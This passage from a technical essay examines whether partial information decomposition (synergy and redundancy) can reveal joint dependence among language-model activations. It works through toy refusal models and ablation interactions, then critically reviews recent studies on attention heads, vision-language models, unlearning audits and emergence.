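The "either" model complies only when both activations are negative. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" for each activation, and "refuse" and "comply" for the behaviour, turns it into a model that refuses only when both activations are positive. The probabilities also match, because each sign occurs half the time. The two models therefore have the same split under any definition that doesn't depend on the labels. Under I_min, both have 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

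On a prompt where the two activations are positive, forcing one to be negative stops the refusal in the "both" model but not in the "either" model. The two models show synergy, but only the first is fragile to this change, so synergy is not a reliable sign of fragility.

The four summary numbers don't distinguish the two models, although the underlying data differ. The "both" model refuses 25% of prompts and the "either" model refuses 75%. Each activation provides 1 bit about refusal in the "both" model, but 1 bit about compliance in the "either" model. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2022) shows that AND, OR and their negations have identical entropies for every combination of variables, so no quantity built only from those entropies can distinguish them.

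Jansma's later causal decomposition also fails to distinguish AND from OR when each input is equally likely to be on or off. It replaces mutual information with the largest change in the average output that we can produce by setting some of the inputs. If each input is on with probability p, setting one input of an AND gate can change the average output by p, while setting both can change it by 1. The decomposition treats p as redundant and the remaining 1 − p as synergistic. For an OR gate, 1 − p is redundant and p is synergistic, so at p = 0.5 both gates are half redundant and half synergistic.

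"Redundant" also has a different meaning in Jansma's method. When an AND gate's inputs are nearly always on, switching off either one usually changes the output, so the method counts most of the causal power as redundant. Such a system is fragile, although people usually associate redundancy with robustness.

### Four runs of the same prompt

To distinguish the "both" and "either" models, we can take a prompt where both activations are on and run it four times: unchanged, with A off, with B off, and with both off. For now, "on" means positive and "off" means negative. Let f be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, with A's state written first. The interaction is

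f(on, on) − f(on, off) − f(off, on) + f(off, off).

We can rearrange this as the effect of A when B is on, minus the effect of A when B is off:

[f(on, on) − f(off, on)] − [f(on, off) − f(off, off)].

In the "both" model, A matters only when B is on, so the interaction (A's effect when B is on minus its effect when B is off) is 1 − 0 = +1. In the "either" model, A matters only when B is off, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. If the model refuses when A and B have the same sign, switching A off stops the refusal when B is on and causes one when B is off, so the interaction is 1 − (−1) = +2.

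The last row of the following table describes a model that samples its responses. It refuses with probability 1 if both activations are on, 1/2 if only one is on, and 0 if neither is. Redundancy and synergy are measured in bits using I_min.

| Model | Unchanged | A off | B off | Both off | Interaction | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses if both are on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
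| Refuses if either is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Refuses if signs agree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies, only A read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypted decision and key, neither read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each activation adds one half to the probability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

The last row shows that synergy doesn't require an interaction, even when the model uses both activations. Their effects add, but the two activations still provide more information together than either does alone. The synergy isn't an artefact of I_min, because any definition with no negative parts gives at least 0.122 bits of synergy.

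An interaction can also occur without synergy. If a model refuses when the signs of A and B agree, but B is positive on every prompt in the study, all the information about refusal is unique to A. Forcing B to be negative would still reveal an interaction of +2, because the interaction is calculated from what the model would do in four particular states, however rare they are, while synergy depends on which combinations of activations occur across the prompts.

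The interaction is also measured in units of behaviour, not bits, and its sign depends on the labels. Swapping "refuse" and "comply" reverses the sign but leaves synergy unchanged, which is why the interaction can separate "both" from "either". Making this distinction doesn't require intervention. Jansma (2022) calculates a signed interaction from the logarithms of observed probabilities. For equally noisy gates, that interaction also has opposite values for AND and OR, and its value for sign agreement is twice its value for AND. But a purely observational score can't show that later layers ignore an activation.

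The interaction alone doesn't identify the rule. A model that refuses only when both activations are off also scores +1, so a study should report the results for all four on/off combinations. Interactions can also cancel out when averaged. If a model refuses when an odd number of three activations are on, the interaction between A and B is +2 when C is on and −2 when C is off, which averages to zero. Aghilar and colleagues prove that several standard pair scores are zero for this rule, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give misleading non-zero values. Their method records the largest positive and largest negative interactions separately.

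Ablating a synergistic pair can do less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each activation alone. In the "both" model, ablating A removes one refusal, ablating B removes one, and ablating both still removes only one. More-than-additive damage is typical of the "either" model, where ablating A or B alone does no damage. It is a common mistake to expect such damage from a synergistic pair, as Mechanistic Validity's *C04 — Partial Information Decomposition* does.

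### AND and OR gates inside language models

Most searches for the components behind a behaviour start with the model running normally and disable one component at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method finds every input to an AND gate but can miss inputs to an OR gate, because removing one of them has no effect. The opposite search, which starts with the activations from an altered prompt and restores one at a time, finds every input to an OR gate but can miss inputs to an AND gate. Both searches find inputs whose effects add together.

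Chen and colleagues therefore ran both searches and classified connections found only in the first as AND, those found only in the second as OR, and those found in both as additive. In GPT-2 Small, removing two AND connections to the same component changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing a single OR connection had little effect. OR gates nearly always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

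The classification depends on the two searches returning similar numbers of connections. If one returns many more, it will include additive connections that the other missed, and the comparison will misclassify them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found relationships that don't fit the gates. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small push the model towards the wrong answer, and two of these did about half as much harm after the researchers ablated a particular earlier head. Each of the two interacts with the earlier head, but calling the pair an AND or OR gate would suggest that both heads contribute to the right answer.

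### What counts as "off"

Real activations rarely have an obvious "off" value. Researchers commonly replace them with zero, their average across prompts, or their value on another prompt. The choice can change the interaction considerably.

In the "both" and "either" models, suppose A and B are uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. Their average is then zero, which is exactly the threshold between on and off, so zero ablation and mean ablation might switch an activation off or do nothing, depending on whether the model counts zero as on. Copying the value from a random prompt switches the activation off only half the time. Doing this independently for A and B divides every interaction by four, so the "both" model scores +0.25 and the "either" model −0.25.

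*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these methods on a single scale. It pairs each prompt with a similar one that should get the opposite answer. The activation's original value is +1, its value on the paired prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. For example, if an activation is 6 on a refused prompt and 4 on its accepted partner, replacing it with a dataset average of 4.5 gives −0.5. Replacing it with zero gives −5, far outside the range between the two prompts' values. An effect of that ablation might come from the extreme value rather than the loss of information about refusal.

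Different interventions give different results in practice. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the effects of copying activations from another prompt and setting them to zero, for the same components of a pretrained model. The effect sizes differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five cases. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), one interaction between groups of attention heads was 6.8 times as large as another under mean ablation, and 5.3 times as large under zero ablation.

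The choice of altered prompt also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a task in which GPT-2 Small should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ranked attention heads by the effect of disabling each one in a normal run, and again by the effect of restoring each one in a run on an altered prompt. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used different names with none repeated. The difference between a head's two effects is an interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are similar.

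Copying values from real prompts keeps each activation within its natural range, but the combination may still be unnatural. If A and B are exact copies, two of the four runs have one on and the other off, which no ordinary prompt produces. Those two runs can show whether the model would withstand damage, but they are weaker evidence about how it normally produces the behaviour.

### When later components compensate

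Ablating an activation also changes everything computed from it, and later components sometimes make up for the loss, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair on the same name task. In the intact model, the right name's score exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57. Three heads contribute heavily to producing the name, but removing all three reduces this margin by only 0.28, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If we treat each group as one source, the interaction is negative, as in the "either" model.

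The same pattern can occur without clearly defined backups. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that ablating a set of early-layer components together in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks did 14 times as much damage as ablating each one individually predicted.

Self-repair can hide joint dependence. Suppose a model refuses only when A and B are both on, but a later component has its own copy of A's information. If we switch A off while B is on, this component restores the refusal. Counting a refusal as 1 and no refusal as 0, the four results are 1 for the unchanged run, 1 with A off, 0 with B off and 0 with both off. The interaction is zero and A seems not to matter, although the intact model uses both activations.

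Freezing the later component at its original output would reveal the joint dependence. Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads this way after removing the main ones, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Researchers can't freeze everything downstream, because then the ablation couldn't affect the output. They first need to identify the components likely to compensate. If they want to know whether a behaviour would survive damage, they should leave self-repair in place.

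Researchers still disagree about how self-repair works. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are active all along, that they normally oppose the main signal, and that weakening the signal also weakens this opposition. They tested this in four larger models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 directions downstream of the main neurons, 68 responded roughly in proportion to changes in the main signal, and 52 of these opposed it. These proportions may not hold more generally, because they selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity.

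Both mechanisms may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, and as it did, backup heads contributed more and other heads stopped suppressing the answer.

Which heads count as backups also depends on the experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the main heads hardly changed the effect of three supposed backups, while the effect of another rose from 0.05 to 0.31. They also found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the margin by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model when those 26 are working, but push it towards the wrong name when the 26 are ablated. A two-by-two result for A and B can therefore change with the state of the rest of the network.

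### Choosing which pairs to test

Synergy can't replace ablation, but it may help researchers choose which pairs of activations to ablate. With 300 prompts, ablating both activations in each of the 8.4 million pairs in a layer of 4,096 activations would take about 2.5 billion runs. Recording the activations for a decomposition takes only 300 runs, although estimating the decomposition for millions of pairs also takes computing time. Testing the 100 most promising pairs by ablating each activation alone and then both together would add at most 90,000 runs.

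Simpler screening methods each miss some kinds of pair. Ranking activations by their individual information misses pairs where the model refuses when two signs agree. Ablating activations one at a time, on prompts where both are on, misses pairs where the model refuses when either is on. Both kinds of pair have substantial synergy, so a decomposition could find them. The decomposition also shows how much a joint pattern matters across ordinary prompts, which we can't learn from an ablation in an unusual state.

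Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, gives an example of this two-stage approach with a different statistic. Xu grouped attention heads that tended to focus strongly on the same inputs, then removed each candidate group and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. In OLMo 1B, removing one group of five heads raised the model's prediction loss by 1.85, while removing five random heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average.

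All four candidate groups from two ordinary language models passed the test. A fifth came from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network. This group's statistical signal was 3.05 standard deviations above that of random partitions, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. Xu compared each group with only five random ones. Xu also used known head functions to help choose the candidates, so the four successes don't show that the statistic would work as well on its own.

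A study that selects pairs by synergy should measure their interactions on new prompts, because many of the highest among millions of synergy estimates will be high by chance. It should also run the same ablations on random pairs whose activations individually carry about as much information about the behaviour as those in the selected pairs. If high-synergy pairs don't show interactions more often than these controls, the decomposition isn't helping to find joint dependence.

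The study should also include some highly redundant pairs, since these may be backups. But the decomposition will miss some backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation and no effect when ablated alone. A better way to find the backups for a known set of components is to remove that set and see which other components become more important. In their tests, this method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

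## What studies of trained language models have found

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, scored the components of several language models by synergy, then disrupted the highest-scoring ones. The most synergistic attention heads were in the middle layers, and disrupting them did more damage than disrupting others. But the target of the decomposition was not a behaviour, and the score can be high even for two unrelated heads.

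### How the head scores work

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they studied the experts, which are the alternative subnetworks the model selects from. Each model answered 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories such as grammar correction, arithmetic and emotional dialogue. At each of the 100 tokens in a response, the researchers recorded the norm, or length, of every head's output vector.

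For each pair of heads, the sources are the two norms at one token, and the target is the same two norms at the next token. This requires an extended method called integrated information decomposition, which classifies information both by how the norms at the current token carry it and by how the norms at the next token carry it. Each classification has four types, which combine to give 16 atoms. The study used two of these, information that is synergistic at both tokens and information that is redundant at both.

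For example, suppose each norm moves above and below its average at random. In half of the responses, the two norms are always on the same side of their averages, and in the other half they are always on opposite sides. Neither norm alone predicts anything about the norms at the next token, but the two together predict whether those norms will be on the same side. This 1 bit of information is synergistic at both tokens, and it need not be related to the words the model produces.

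For each head, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged these values over tokens, prompts and all pairs that included the head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. This difference is relative, so a head can rank near the top with very little synergy in bits.

In every model family, the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and the early and late layers as the most redundant. Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from throughout its training, lacked this pattern at first and developed it gradually. The pattern therefore comes from training, not from the architecture alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare it with the human brain, where earlier work found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in areas linked to complex thought.

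### What the scores can miss or mistake

Because a norm discards direction, the analysis cannot distinguish outputs with the same length but opposite effects. The norm also partly reflects how focused the head's attention is, because the output is a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the text. If the head attends to a single vector of length 5, the norm is 5, but it falls to about 3.54 if the head divides its attention equally between two such vectors at right angles. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

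A more serious problem is that it is unclear which redundancy measure the study used. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas describe the study, which Rosas co-wrote, as using minimum mutual information. Minimum mutual information seems more likely, since the I_min formula sums over discrete outcomes and the norms are continuous.

Suppose heads A and B are independent, and each head's norm carries half a bit of information about its own next value. There is no synergy between them in the everyday sense. The minimum mutual information method calculates the atoms by first assigning a value to every combination of present and next norms. Where a row or column refers to redundancy, the value is the smallest of the mutual informations involved.

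| Present norms | Next pair | Next A | Next B | Redundant in next A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundant in A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find the information that is synergistic at both tokens, we take the first number in each row, subtract the middle two and add the last. This gives 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Combining these four results in the same way gives 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 1 bit. The synergy score therefore equals all the information the independent heads carry about the next token, and their redundancy score is 0. Other atoms are negative, which keeps the total at 1 bit.

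This is the same mistake as in the four-drinks example, where equal amounts of information were treated as the same information. For any two independent heads, the synergy score is twice the information that the less predictable of their two norms carries about its own next value. A head can therefore rank high in synergy because its norm changes slowly and is largely independent of other heads.

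We don't know whether this explains the middle-layer pattern, but the reported results don't rule it out. Pairing A's norms from one prompt with B's norms from another would help test this. If the synergy scores stayed about the same, they would reflect how steady each head is, not how the two work together.

### Ablation, noise and fine-tuning

To test whether the highest-ranked heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated more and more heads, either in order of synergy rank or at random. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's. They fed both models the intact model's response, so early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, ablating heads or experts in synergy order changed the predictions more than ablating in random order.

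They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter of heads and least when it affected the most redundant heads. The drop for randomly chosen heads was in between.

These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but much weaker evidence that those heads matter jointly, because neither experiment compares ablating two heads together with ablating each alone. Even if every head only added its own contribution, ablating the largest contributors first would do more damage than ablating heads at random.

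The top-ranked heads are also mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so the experiments may only show that middle layers matter more. Random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison. Alternatively, the top heads may matter because no other heads are similar enough to replace them.

In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than updating a random half (by about 1.4 between-run standard deviations) or the most redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs per method. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked solutions, they found no significant difference.

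One suggested explanation is that synergistic heads help with generalisation, which reinforcement learning encourages, but not with memorisation. However, the two kinds of training used different data sets, which could also explain the difference between them. The comparison still suggests that the choice of heads matters for reinforcement learning, although the heads' depth could again be the reason.

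### A similar study of reasoning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, calculated almost the same scores for five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They state that they used minimum mutual information and assumed Gaussian variables, so their scores can have the problem described above. Because of the Gaussian assumption, the scores would also miss the synergy in the earlier example, where the two norms are on the same side of their averages in half of the responses and on opposite sides in the other half.

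The synergistic heads were again mostly away from the first and last layers, though not always in the exact middle. In Qwen3-4B, they were in the early-to-middle layers. When Zhang and colleagues instead scored each layer using only its multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately, synergy rose gradually towards the later middle layers.

They also ablated attention heads in Gemma3-12B-IT, except those in the first and last layers. GSM8K accuracy fell fastest when they started with the most synergistic heads and slowest when they started with the most redundant. Excluding the first and last layers makes it slightly less likely that the heads' depth explains the difference, but the comparison still did not match heads by layer.

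Their other experiments are stronger evidence that middle layers do something distinctive. They gave a model word sequences that follow the same rule in different vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Classifiers trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked best on the other when they used the middle layers' contributions to the activations. In separate tests, removing a middle layer's contribution tended to disturb later layers more than removing an outer layer's. These results do not depend on the synergy scores, but they also do not show that particular heads work jointly. Zhang and colleagues say their interventions support functional importance but do not fully specify the algorithm.

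### Images, questions and answers

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) has the target closest to a discrete behaviour. The target is the model's choice among two to four answers to a question about an image. The two sources are the average of the vectors that represent the image and the average of the vectors that represent the text. Xiu and colleagues used the BROJA definition and estimated the four parts by training neural networks. They did this for 26 models with 0.5 billion to 90 billion parameters.

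To see what a model would answer from the text alone, researchers replaced the image vectors with random noise that had the same mean and spread. They replaced the text vectors instead to see what it would answer from the image alone. Redundancy and information unique to the image were consistently small, so most of the differences were in synergy and information unique to the text.

Models with more synergy were clearly more accurate on MMBench, which covers general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the image. The link was weaker on Reefknot, another test for such errors, and on PMC-VQA, which contains medical questions.

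| Data set | Rank correlation of synergy with accuracy | Rank correlation of synergy with accuracy lost when the image is removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.40 |

We should expect a positive correlation in the last column, even though it comes from an intervention. Once we know the text, the information the image adds is its unique information plus the synergy. Since the image has little unique information, synergy roughly measures how much the answer depends on the image. The result is a useful check on the estimates, but it does not show how the model combines the image with the question.

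Xiu and colleagues ran three of the four conditions needed to measure an interaction: both sources intact, only the image intact, and only the text intact. The missing condition is noise in both. Because the sources are the model's inputs, the full set would show joint dependence on the image and the question, but would not identify the internal activations that combine them.

Xiu and colleagues also decomposed the predictions obtained by applying the model's final output step to earlier layers. Synergy usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers and rose sharply at the last one. This pattern excludes two of the larger models, which gave no meaningful predictions at intermediate layers. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low during the training stage that only aligned image vectors with the language model, then rose when the model learned to follow instructions about images. They describe their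 method as correlational.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, intervened on heads inside similar models. They masked the image, the text or both, and compared the direction of each head's output under these conditions and with the unmasked input. They call a head a "synergy head" if neither the image nor the text dominates its output. This could include a head that only adds the two together, and they say that their synergy score is not a true measure of synergy. Changing the balance between image and text in these heads reduced hallucinations, which is causal evidence that the balance matters but not evidence about synergistic information in the sense used here.

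### Information that remains after unlearning

Unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some of a model's training data without retraining it from scratch. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses partial information decomposition to check whether unlearning works. The sources are the original and unlearned models' final-layer activations for the same text, and the target is whether that text belongs to the data the model was supposed to forget. Information about the target that is unique to the original model counts as forgotten, and redundant information, which is present in both models, counts as residual knowledge.

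They estimated redundancy by training a logistic regression on each model's activations and penalising the two regressions for giving different predictions. This definition of redundancy is stricter than I_min. Predictions from two independent sources can always match only if both are constant, so the redundancy is 0. For the model that refuses only when two independent activations are positive, this definition gives 0 bits, compared with 0.311 bits under I_min. It suits an audit that checks whether the same information can still be read from the activations.

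One benchmark consists of 200 fictional author profiles. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after five unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | Forgotten (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

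A model retrained without the data had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. This control suggests that the classifiers were detecting what the model had learned, not just differences in subject matter between the two sets of profiles.

However, forgotten and residual information should add up to the same total in every row, because that total is the information the original model's activations contain about the target, and the original model doesn't change. Instead, the totals differ by 0.26 bits, almost as much as the 0.33-bit range in residual knowledge. The two other models in the study show the same trend. The methods may still be in the right order, but the exact values are hard to trust.

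Residual knowledge also correlated with how often attacks recovered the supposedly forgotten information, at 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. This supports using residual knowledge as a warning sign. But it isn't evidence about joint dependence, because the two sources are in different models, so no computation could use any synergy between them.

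### A report of redundancy among three heads

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) reports that groups of three heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama are consistently redundant. The analysis has no target variable. It represents each head by the sequence of positions it attends to most, then measures how these sequences vary together across 500 GSM8K examples.

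These results seem to have a different explanation. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer has a mutual information of 6.215 nats, which is ln 500, the maximum possible with 500 examples. Mutual information reaches this maximum when each head produces a different sequence for every example, so that either head's sequence identifies the example. The same problem came up earlier with exact activation values, which were different for every prompt.

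If each of three heads identifies the example, all of their separate and joint entropies are ln 500. With the sign convention in Bouchaffra's appendix, the value for the three heads is

−(H_A + H_B + H_C − H_AB − H_AC − H_BC + H_ABC) = −ln 500 = −6.215 nats.

The value is negative regardless of how the heads behave. The value of −5.403 reported for heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2 is consistent with the same explanation. If heads 0 and 2 identify the example and head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 nats, the formula gives exactly −5.403, and Bouchaffra does report that head 1 has a lower entropy than the others.

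Shuffling one head's sequences across the examples would destroy any real relationship between the heads but leave all of these values unchanged, so the values are not evidence of redundancy.

Bouchaffra also ranked heads using their entropies and pairwise mutual informations, then removed the lowest-ranked 20% from GPT-2. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when heads were removed at random. But if the example can be identified from any pair of heads in a layer, this ranking depends only on each head's own entropy. The result may show that heads with less varied attention are safer to remove, but it does not depend on the values for groups of three.

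### How the studies compare

None of these studies estimates information with the nearest-neighbour method for a discrete target and continuous sources. Zhang and colleagues use nearest neighbours only to estimate how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy.

| Study | Sources | Target | Redundancy and estimator | What the interventions or attacks test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norms of two heads or experts | The same norms at the next token | I_min or minimum mutual information; public code | Importance of groups of heads |
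| Zhang and colleagues | Norms of two heads or layers | The same norms at the next token | Minimum mutual information; Gaussian | Importance of heads and layers |
| Xiu and colleagues | Average image and text vectors | The model's answer | BROJA; neural networks | Dependence on the image |
| Qin and colleagues | Image and text inputs to a head | The head's output | None; similarity of directions | Effect of the balance between image and text |
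| Goel and colleagues | Final layers of two models | Whether the text was to be forgotten | Classifiers that must agree | Whether forgotten data can be recovered |
| Bouchaffra | Most-attended positions in up to three heads | None | None; entropies from counts | Effect of removing heads |

The interventions on heads show causal effects, and the image-removal test shows that answers depend on the image. The synergy values and their correlations with accuracy are only statistical. No study ablated each member of a synergistic pair alone and then both together, so none directly shows that a behaviour depends jointly on two internal activations.

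### Does emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas use the results on attention heads to support a broader argument. They say researchers often call a system emergent, or more than the sum of its parts, without a shared definition. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

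In one example, language-model agents worked in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The groups passed two tests for emergence. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did, which suggests that the agents needed both a shared aim and different roles.

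The proposal is reasonable as a necessary condition, because if the parts separately provide everything that the whole does, it is hard to see what "more than the sum" could mean. But synergy above zero can be very easy to find.

One of their tests checks whether two parts have synergistic information about their joint future. The independent heads from the earlier example pass this test when synergy is computed with minimum mutual information. The pair carries 1 bit and each head carries 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. BROJA gives a synergy of 0. Minimum mutual information gives the highest synergy of the definitions without negative parts, so it makes this test easiest to pass.

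Another test compares how well a collective quantity predicts its own future with how well the separate parts predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next).

A positive Ψ counts as evidence of emergence, but adding two unrelated numbers can be enough to produce one. Suppose V is the sum of two independent Gaussian norms with equal variances, and each norm has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value. V carries 1.20 bits about its next value, while the two norms separately carry a total of 0.75 bits about that same value, so Ψ is 0.45 bits.

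Riedl and Rosas might accept this result, since they describe the synergy in their example of people working with AI as coming from an additive process. If they do, emergence in their sense does not require the parts to interact. Following their reporting guidelines would reveal the problem with the first test, because they recommend trying a target made of two independent sources, for which minimum mutual information and BROJA give different results. The agent study also controlled for each agent's tendency to repeat its own behaviour, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no comparable control for heads.

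Riedl and Rosas answer four objections, including the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They reply that simpler measures are useful but mix up different kinds of information, and that the decomposition can serve as a way of thinking even when nobody calculates it. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it weakens their claim to offer a falsifiable criterion, because a criterion cannot be tested unless someone calculates it.

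The second objection is that O-information, which measures the balance of redundancy and synergy among many variables, would work just as well. The reply is that O-information is a practical summary but cannot separate the two. This is correct, because it gives only their net balance, as synergy minus redundancy does for two sources.

A third objection is that other frameworks already study interactions among many parts. Causal abstraction, for example, is used to find higher-level variables that explain how a network computes. Riedl and Rosas answer that such frameworks don't identify the type of information an interaction provides about a target. They are right, but for joint dependence, the effect of an intervention matters more than the type of information.

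Riedl and Rosas accept that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams work by different mechanisms, and critics may object that they are too different to compare. Riedl and Rosas say that the usefulness of the comparison will depend on whether their predictions hold. For example, they predict that a reasoning model will have less synergy in each pass through the network than an ordinary model, because it can spread the work over many written steps. They would count this prediction as false if the reasoning model had as much synergy or more.

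Their guidelines warn that a correlational decomposition cannot support causal claims, and that synergy in a system's behaviour doesn't establish synergy in its mechanism. Even so, they list the ablation of synergistic heads as causal evidence. The ablation shows that the heads causally affect the model's performance, but not that they are important because of the synergy between them.
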